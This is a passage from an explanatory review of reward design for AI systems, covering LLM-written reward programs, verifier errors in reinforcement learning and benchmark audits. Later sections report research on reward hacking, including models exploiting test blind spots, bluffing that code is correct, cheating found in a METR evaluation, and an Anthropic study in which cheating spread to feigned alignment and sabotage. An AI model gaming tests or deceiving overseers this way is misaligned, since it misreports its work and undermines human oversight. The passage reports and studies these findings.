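Developers can also build the idea into training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a reward model to estimate the intention behind a prompt and favour answers that fit it, in order to give less credit to features that would appear whatever the user had asked. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deletes some details from a description of an image and rewards an assistant for recovering them from a simulated user who may lose patience. The full description provides a known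 intention to score against. But somebody had already put every deleted detail into words, whereas Alice had never thought about lava.

### Too cautious or too confident

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If it compares every option with staying still, it may not move at all. In an office with a new carpet, it would be useless until somebody told it the carpet was safe.

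The usual reply is that the agent can ask questions, and designers can control how often it does. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model on a reward equal to its accuracy minus a fixed penalty for each question and each word, and tells the model what those penalties are. It also helps to weigh the stakes. If harmful lava has a probability of 1 per cent and carries a penalty of 10, asking a question improves the average result by only 0.06, so the robot should take the short path without asking. If the penalty is 10,000, asking improves the average result by almost 4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that it is often better to act first when users can easily correct the result. This makes sense for answering a question, but not for a robot that might drive into lava, because the correction would come too late.

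A wrong model of the designer is harder to fix. The formula treats bad proxies as random errors, yet most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake. Given the reward that favoured drinking for ever and never eating, an agent using inverse reward design would take this behaviour as a demonstration of what the expert wanted. A lower β would make the agent less sure of this, but would not show which way the expert had erred. The best defence of the method is that designers normally watch their agents in training and would probably notice one that never ate.

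Overestimating the person's skill can also do harm. In the 2016 navigation experiment, the robot did best when it expected the person to be good but imperfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, many different rewards led to the same path, so the person had no way to show which was right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from an action depends on its model of the person's whole policy. For example, someone who makes one paperclip and one staple could like both equally or could be teaching the robot.

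Models of users have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trained an agent with a simulated user that answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The agent soon did little except ask whether the user had anything else to add. Training it then required a stricter simulated user.

The most serious failure occurs when the true reward is not among those the robot considers, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Mindermann and colleagues gave their simulated designers true rewards in which features interacted, but let the robot consider only weighted sums of single features. The robot became confident in its estimate and then behaved badly in new environments. Caution does not protect against this, because a robot detects no risk when all the rewards it considers possible agree. When the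 researchers let the robot consider interactions, the same simple questions led to much better behaviour.

A designer who discovers a missing feature can add it later, and work by He and Dragan shows how the robot can then reinterpret all the earlier rewards with that feature included. Someone still has to notice that the feature is missing. A language model might help by suggesting possibilities the designer has overlooked, such as lava damaging the robot, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models part of a person's goals and asked them to name the full set. With the better of two prompts, a Gemma model was completely right in 13 per cent of cases in one comparison and 22 per cent in another, while a Qwen model was completely right in 19 and 52 per cent.

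## Can language models write reward functions from descriptions?

Language models often fail to name everything a person wants, but they may still be good at turning a stated goal into code. Designers usually write this code by trial and error, but several systems now have a language model write and adjust it. The designer supplies a task description and a simulator's code, and the system returns a reward program.

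### Eureka's loop

Most later systems build on a loop introduced by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, receives the task description and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can refer to, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some contain errors, but at least one of the 16 ran in every environment the researchers tried.
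3. A standard learning algorithm trains an agent on each working program.
4. A fitness function, which people wrote beforehand, scores the trained agents. The system keeps the program whose agent scores highest.
5. The model receives that program, along with a record of how the fitness score and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs, and the loop starts again.

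Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, so the system could try up to 400 reward functions for each task. The record of each reward term's values during training helps the model decide what to change. If a term's value hardly changed, for example, the agent could not improve it, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When the researchers gave the model only the fitness score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

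The Eureka paper compares rewards written by Eureka with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent after limiting the effect of extreme scores. In the detailed results, Eureka equalled or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

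The experts had an advantage because the settings of the learning algorithm had been tuned for their rewards. Eureka also had one, since it picked its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that was then used to score the result. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can search for rewards that raise a given score, but whether a higher score means better agreement with the description depends on the fitness function.

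### A reward for "walk forward smoothly"

Suppose a designer asks for a robot that can "walk forward smoothly". A model might write this program, which runs once per second:

```python
def reward(forward_speed, torso_shake, fallen):
    progress = min(forward_speed, 1.5)  # metres per second
    return progress - 0.5 * torso_shake - 20 * fallen
```

None of the program's numbers comes from the designer's sentence. The program stops rewarding extra speed at 1.5 metres per second, although the designer gave no speed. It treats smoothness as a steady torso, but the designer might have meant gentle footsteps or gradual changes in motor force. The factor of 0.5 determines how much speed the robot should give up to shake less. The penalty for a fall cancels the reward from about 13 seconds of walking at full speed, and the program doesn't specify whether a fall ends the run. Even "forward" could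 mean the direction the robot is facing or a fixed direction across the room.

The table shows how three ways of moving would score over a minute without falls.

| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Torso shake | Reward | Reward with the shake penalty doubled | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 42 | 36 | 48 m |
| Fast, jerky steps | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60 | 30 | 90 m |
| Shuffling without lifting the feet | 1.2 | 0.1 | 69 | 66 | 72 m |

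The program ranks jerky steps above steady ones, but doubling the penalty for shaking reverses that order. The shuffle ranks first in both cases because it keeps the torso level. A designer who wanted the robot to lift its feet would have to add that requirement to the description or the code.

### Where the intention enters

Now suppose the system searches for a better program and uses distance covered as its fitness function. A program that produces steady steps scores 48, and one that produces jerky steps scores 90. The search discards the program that better expresses "smoothly", even if the language model interpreted the word exactly as the designer did. The description influences which programs the model proposes, but the system chooses among them by fitness score.

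Ma and colleagues print each task description next to its fitness function, and some descriptions match their functions poorly. In one task, two robot hands should pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so an agent can get full marks without pouring anything.

In two of the door tasks, the fitness function matches the task's name, but the description gives the opposite goal. DoorOpenInward is described as closing an open door, yet success is a door-handle distance above 0.5. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, yet success is a distance below 0.5. The system could still find a good reward for either task, because programs that did the opposite of the description would get higher fitness scores. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that the model followed the description.

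Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not fully match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may not have one. In a further experiment, they replaced the automatic record with everyday-language comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of this robot with videos of the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait. The fitness function for this task measured only forward progress, so it would have favoured the faster robot.

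*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also found that human feedback helped in a racing game. All ten runs with human feedback produced a valid agent, but only three of ten did when the language model relied on its own feedback. The runs without human feedback probably did worse because their agents tended to exceed the limits on collisions and time off the track. One of these runs still produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, an established expert-level racing agent, so the model could write an excellent reward without human help, but not reliably.

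The language model can also write the test of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) does this using the task description and data from the agent's runs, without any human definition of success. This saves people from writing a fitness function but removes an independent check. If a model takes "smoothly" to mean a steady torso when it writes the reward, it will probably use the same meaning in the test, and the shuffling robot will pass.

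### Scoring videos against the instruction

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fitness function with a score for how well the agent's behaviour matches the instruction. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to break an instruction into subtasks and write candidate rewards. After training, GPT-5 examines videos of each agent and the logged values of its reward terms, then scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

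One instruction told a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. An agent trained with Eureka threw the package instead. One of RDA's early agents pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso, and GPT-5 scored it 0.5 on the subtask of placing both hands on the package. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the weaker of the two hand contacts, so an agent with only one hand on the package would get no credit for pushing it. RDA's agents were delivering the package successfully by the second round, but their agreement with the instruction was then only about 0.30. It rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds.

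Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 16 simulated tasks. They had GPT-4.1 rate videos for agreement with the instruction on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. They measured success with each benchmark's own test of whether the agent had reached the goal.

| Tasks | Measure | Human-written shaped reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Agreement | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
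| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Agreement | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.08 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |

RDA and Eureka differ most on the humanoid tasks, where there are more ways to reach the goal while ignoring part of the instruction. Both used the same language model and computing budget in this comparison, so neither explains the difference. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to Eureka's loop raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised agreement by only 0.02, but it increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

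These results depend on how well the models judge videos. GPT-5 chose the rewards and GPT-4.1 rated the final behaviour. Both models come from the same company, so they may make similar mistakes. A hand that only appears to touch the box could fool both, much as a robot hand in front of a ball once fooled human evaluators. Lee and colleagues list imperfect judgement of fine visual detail as a limitation. Picking the highest-scoring candidate also favours rewards that GPT-5 has overrated. Rating the final agents with a different model reduces this bias but may not remove it.

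RDA also needs an instruction that already includes the requirements that matter. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so the researchers wrote their own, including the requirement to maintain contact. If the instruction had been only "get the package to the target", RDA would have had no basis for rejecting a throw.

### Searching for a higher task score

Other researchers have kept the fitness function and improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and combines parts of the better ones. In one prompt, it tells the language model that the new reward "should have a higher task score". *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable parts, such as a term for speed and another for balance, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of parts from the pool. If every new version in a round performs much worse than the best so far,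 the system goes back to the previous pool.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks, using about 80 training runs per task for each system. MLREF's average score was 25.2 per cent higher than the best competitor's on seven tasks grouped as locomotion, and 6.6 per cent higher on ten manipulation tasks. It came first on only four of the locomotion tasks and two of the manipulation tasks, while Eureka came first on five of the manipulation tasks. Much of MLREF's advantage therefore comes from large gains on a few tasks. On one of these, opening a cabinet, MLREF scored 0.997 and the next best system scored 0.701.

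All of these figures are task scores. RF-Agent scored a perfect 1.000 on the kettle task, for example, but the fitness function that Ma and colleagues published for that task doesn't require any pouring. MLREF also uses the task score to weight the terms of its reward, based partly on how closely each term rises and falls with the score during training. If a walking robot covers more ground as it learns but also shakes more, a term that rewards smoothness will fall as the score rises. MLREF would then tend to give that term less weight, even if the designer had asked for smooth walking.

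*STRIDE* uses a similar loop to make a simulated humanoid sprint on flat, wavy and uneven ground. It reports an improvement of about 250 per cent over Eureka, based on the best task score from five training runs. The paper says STRIDE needs no task-specific prompts, but the prompt it includes describes a running style like Usain Bolt's, with a forward tilt of 20 to 25 degrees, steps of 2.5 to 3 metres and set ranges of movement for the hips, knees, ankles, shoulders and elbows. If Eureka received a plainer description, the comparison partly measures the value of this hand-written specification of good running.

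The most recent system in this line, presented in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), divides a task into short subtasks and generates guidance for each stage. The paper argues that earlier methods treat a task as a whole, so their rewards are complex and they often need human feedback or an extensive search. Simpler code for each stage should be easier to write correctly, but someone or something still has to judge whether the stages together achieve what the designer wanted.

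### Asking people to judge

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had people judge whether an agent's behaviour matched a written request. Their system, L2HR, writes one reward for choosing the next subtask and another for carrying it out. The reward for choosing subtasks can depend on the previous choice, so it can express a request such as delivering all supplies of one type before switching to another. A reward based only on the current state cannot express that request if the state doesn't record the previous delivery, as in the example of the recycling bins in two rooms.

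GPT-4o wrote the rewards without feedback from a fitness function. The system trained agents on these rewards together with an existing reward for the task, then discarded the agents that failed to complete the task. Qian and colleagues showed videos of the remaining agents to 30 online participants, half of whom judged a rescue game and half a cooking game. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed a written specification. In the rescue game, agents trained with L2HR averaged 4.64 overall, against 3.46 for agents trained with an ordinary reward written by the same model. In the cooking game, where the specification was an order for chopping vegetables, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

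An ordinary reward could have expressed the chopping order, but only with long, fragile code that inferred from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. L2HR's reward could refer directly to an action such as "chop onion". Only one of the ordinary rewards that allowed the agent to finish the task got the order right. Giving a language model suitable concepts can therefore matter as much as the wording of the request.

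Human ratings and coded tests did not fully agree. In the cooking game, 93 per cent of L2HR's agents passed a hand-written test of the chopping order, but only 71 per cent received a perfect rating from every participant. This gap may partly reflect individual mistakes, since one lower rating was enough to exclude an agent from the 71 per cent.

Participants in the study saw only agents that had completed the task, so their ratings do not count failures. They also judged the behaviour against a specification the researchers had written, so the ratings measure how well the agent followed the text, not whether the text described what its author wanted. The students in the Eureka experiment likewise chose between videos of a robot whose behaviour someone else had specified. A stronger test would ask people to describe a behaviour they want, train an agent from the description, and have the same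 people judge the result.

The five main systems define success in different ways:

| System | How it chose among rewards | What the main results measured |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | Human-written fitness function | Task score, plus human preference in one experiment |
| *STRIDE* | Predefined fitness function | Task score |
| RDA, by Lee and colleagues | GPT-5's comparison of videos with the instruction | Agreement with the instruction, rated by GPT-4.1, and task success |
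| L2HR, by Qian and colleagues | A minimum level of task completion | Agreement with the specification, measured by code and by human ratings |
| MLREF, by Liu and colleagues | Fitness function | Task score |

### Reading the generated code

A reward program has an advantage over a reward model because a designer can read it before training. Anyone who reads the walking program can see that it deducts 20 points for a fall and ask whether that is enough. The designer can also apply the checks engineers use on hand-written rewards, such as comparing the scores of a crash and a parked car. If the agent misbehaves, the designer can change one line without collecting new comparisons.

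Reading the code is less useful for predicting what an agent will learn. The walking program contains nothing about shuffling, and a designer might notice that possibility only after watching a trained robot. Resemblance to an expert's reward is not a reliable guide either. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but still produced much higher task scores. The designer should also read the fitness function, or the instructions for the model that scores the videos, because these determine which reward program the system returns.

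All five systems in the table worked in simulation, where the code can read exact positions, speeds and contact forces. A program can reward firm contact with both hands because the simulator provides the contact for each hand. But no simulator variable measures whether an office is tidy, and a real cleaning robot would have to judge that from camera images. The generated program could call a neural network to make the judgement, but the designer would again be unable to read the most important part of the reward.

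## Do automatic tests capture what was asked?

Some tasks are easier to check than tidying an office. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the right one, or run code and check the result. Developers of language models use such checks as rewards, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on it.

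The program that does the checking is a verifier. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a test suite, which is a list of inputs with expected results. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
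3. The training algorithm compares each answer with its group by computing A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage (A) of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The calculation uses only the test results, so a wrong answer that passes is reinforced as much as a correct one.

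### Three tests for a sorting function

Suppose a user asks for a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. The suite has three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] should give [4, 5], and an empty list should give an empty list. A model might write this:

```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

Using `set` removes repeated numbers, so the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. It still passes the tests because no list in the suite contains a repeat.

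| Program | Verdict | Correct? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list | Pass | Yes | None |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | Pass | No | False positive |
| Returns stored answers for the three test lists | Pass | No | False positive |
| Sorts every list, but under a function name the tests don't expect | Fail | Yes, if the request gave no name | False negative |

The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

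A fourth test with a repeated number would catch the function above, but it might miss one that mishandles negative numbers. For sorting, instead of comparing the output with stored results, the designer can test the general rule that it must be in order and contain each number as often as the input does. Few software requests can be reduced to such a short rule.

### Auditing two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for comparing models on a fixed set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, whose programmers had already fixed them. A model sees a description of each problem but not the tests its fix must pass. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

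OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4 per cent had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem's description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a fix for three.

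The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full set is faulty. An audit of failures is also much better at finding false negatives than false positives, which would be among the passes. Gupta and Joshi cite another audit that looked for false positives. For 28.5 per cent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified problems, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

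OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. Models' pass rate on these problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the problems broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 per cent. Weak tests that would pass an incomplete fix were the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all the problems in the engineers' review, against 4.1 per cent in the automated review.

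If about 30 per cent of the problems are broken and a model passes 80 per cent of them all, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and recall of training data may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the problem description omitted, which it had apparently recalled from the software's published release notes.

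Both benchmarks are used for evaluation, so their faults produce misleading scores but do not change the model. When a faulty test suite supplies the reward during training, the model adapts to the faults.

### Errors that average out

Some of these faults do little harm in training. If the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, and are otherwise random, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

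J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a test gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent give wrong answers an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9. Training still favours correct answers, but the difference in average reward, J, is 0.7 instead of the 1 that an error-free test would give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in a simplified model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that random errors mainly slow learning while J is above 0. No learning occurs when J is 0, and wrong answers come to dominate when it is below 0.

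Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how wrong test results affect training, using short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with probability p. A reversal changes the push on the model from A to −A, so the average push is (1 − 2p)A, which points the right way as long as p is below one half. With correct test results, training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 0.487 to 0.890. The final score was within one point of that with up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, and about two points lower with 30 per cent. It fell substantially at 40 per cent.

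The margins of error are wider than these differences. At 20 per cent, the effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing results for individual answers instead of whole groups seemed to do more damage, although most of those comparisons used only one or two runs. Gupta and Joshi add that tolerance varies between models, and that one Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of its rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4.

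The conclusion also depends on the verifier's errors being drawn at random each time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. The sorting function that drops repeated numbers passes its three tests every time, so more training does not average out the mistake.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added persistent errors to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also kept a perfect checker so they could track the model's true accuracy.

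| Error in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, because the model first has to drop the format |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
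| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6 per cent with a perfect checker, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" error and 0.6 per cent with the "python" error. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. But the model learned to include "python" by writing something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. It did this instead of the arithmetic, and so unlearned how to do the arithmetic.

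The error rate before training would not have predicted this. Suppose a checker accepts 1 per cent of a model's wrong answers, all of one recognisable kind. If the model learns to give only that kind, the false positive rate becomes 100 per cent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, an error that occurred only half the time did not have this effect, because the gain was too small.

Persistent false negatives are less dangerous because the model gains by avoiding them, but they still hurt performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which repairing a mathematics checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an appeals process for rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate during training, and adjusts the updates to match. Nobody has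 tested this correction against a false positive that a model can exploit.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task with an easy shortcut. A small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers to new problems, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

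The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find by training the model, before the reward training, on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the examples were correct, 30 per cent used the shortcut and 40 per cent would fail. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the starting mixture. When 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy and reward rose together. At 30 per cent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning.

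Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot show whether the accepted answers are correct. Two verifiers can give exactly the same verdicts even though one accepts only correct answers and the other accepts many wrong ones. Training produces the same record in both cases, so no monitor that relies only on the verdicts can distinguish them. Somebody has to check the answers in another way.

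Their remedy uses such audits. When an audit finds that an accepted answer is wrong, the algorithm makes that kind of answer less likely, but cancels any part of the change that would lower the overall pass rate. If the pass rate holds steady while wrong accepted answers become rarer, correct ones must become more common. Accuracy on new problems rose from 2.2 to 97.2 per cent when every accepted answer was audited, and to 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were. The audits in this experiment were always right, but audits of a large piece of software would be expensive and sometimes mistaken.

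### Wrong programs from real test suites

The errors in these two experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors in a test suite that researchers already use for training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, and registered the main comparison and its pass mark in advance.

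The copy trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy. On 292 new tasks, scored with the larger kind of test suite, it finished 0.20 points behind. The statistical upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming the model.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Only 47.57 per cent were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of something else, such as a mistake in the larger suite, an input that the task did not allow or a time limit. The estimate had started at 68.84 per cent and fell as Zhang excluded such cases more strictly. The count of the original tests' errors therefore depended on a larger suite that also contained errors.

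The share of reward that went to false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training. Zhang also describes a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. It takes 16 answers per task from the untrained model and runs both suites on them. The tasks that looked weak were largely the ones that later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

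Copying the hint worked on every problem in Moya and colleagues' task, whereas dropping repeated numbers works only on tasks whose tests contain no repeats and is penalised on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that this difference explains much of the disagreement between studies. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. When every problem had its own wrong answer, the average share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13 per cent to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the final share averaged 16 per cent, but runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. With a larger learning step, the shared error grew in all ten runs.

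According to one account, training on a problem makes a wrong answer less likely across the whole network if the problem's test rejects it, and more likely if the test accepts it. On that view, designers should fix the errors that a model tends to repeat across problems. In the multiplication task, two fixes that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Claims that no test can confirm

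A developer could try to find these errors by training a model to classify programs as correct or buggy. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) points out that tests can confirm only that a program is buggy. If the model labels a program buggy and supplies an input that triggers the bug, a computer can check this by running the program, but passing tests do not prove that a program is correct.

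Suppose a model gets a reward of b for calling a program correct without proof and r for giving a working example of a bug, which it manages with probability p. If the program has a bug that the tests miss, bluffing that it is correct earns b for certain and an honest attempt to show the bug earns pr on average, so honesty earns more when pr/b is above 1. One of the coding models succeeded in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. In the experiments, the model ended up bluffing almost every time in many of the runs that started below this threshold, but in none that started above it. When r was high enough to make pr/b equal to 3, both coding models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs faulty.

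### What else a model learns when cheating pays

Most of the wrong programs in Zhang's study look like honest attempts. A model can also pass the tests by deliberately cheating, and this may affect how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models.

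The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools.

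The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that taking the shortcut was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer developed the wider misbehaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits this technique, called inoculation prompting, to Wichers et al. (2025) and Tan et al. (2025). The usual explanation is that what a model learns from an action depends on the context. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may strengthen a general tendency to deceive or break rules, whereas a model that takes a permitted shortcut is doing what it was told.

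*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested part of this independently, using arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass by interfering with the check. Two models trained with an inoculating instruction took the shortcut almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the cheating almost disappeared. They measured only the shortcut, so the result does not show whether inoculation also prevented sabotage or deception.

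Inoculation does not fix the reward. A model that cheats on nearly every training problem earns almost nothing for solving one properly, so it has little reason to get better at the task. The Anthropic study also gave the model knowledge of the cheats, so it is good evidence that cheating can spread into other misconduct but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked against this spread.

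### Counting a cheat as a success

Someone has to decide which ways of passing a test count as cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to decide this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

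| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting them as successes mixes the model's skill at defeating tests with its skill at the tasks themselves.

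METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't specify whether the model may look for the expected answer, the model can act on one interpretation while the evaluator grades by another. Adding tests would not resolve this, because judging the result of each new test would require the same missing rule.

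## Can written criteria serve as a reward?

Many requests have answers that a program can't test. For example, a parent who asks about a baby's fever needs an answer that gets the urgency right and is short enough to act on. Developers can still describe in ordinary language what a good answer should do, and have a language model judge answers against that description.

### From principles to rubrics

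Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a list of general principles. A language model decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Anthropic began training its Claude models this way in 2023 and has since given a longer constitution a more central role. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and sample answers and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. The current version, *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes what Claude should be like to be both safe and beneficial. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, it emphasizes reasoning from principles over rigid rules but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

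OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says it defines how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior".

Principles like these apply to every conversation, so whoever ranks two answers has to work out what the principles imply for that conversation. A rubric spells this out in advance for a single prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI and cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and others, among the works that replaced one fixed set of principles with separate criteria for each prompt.

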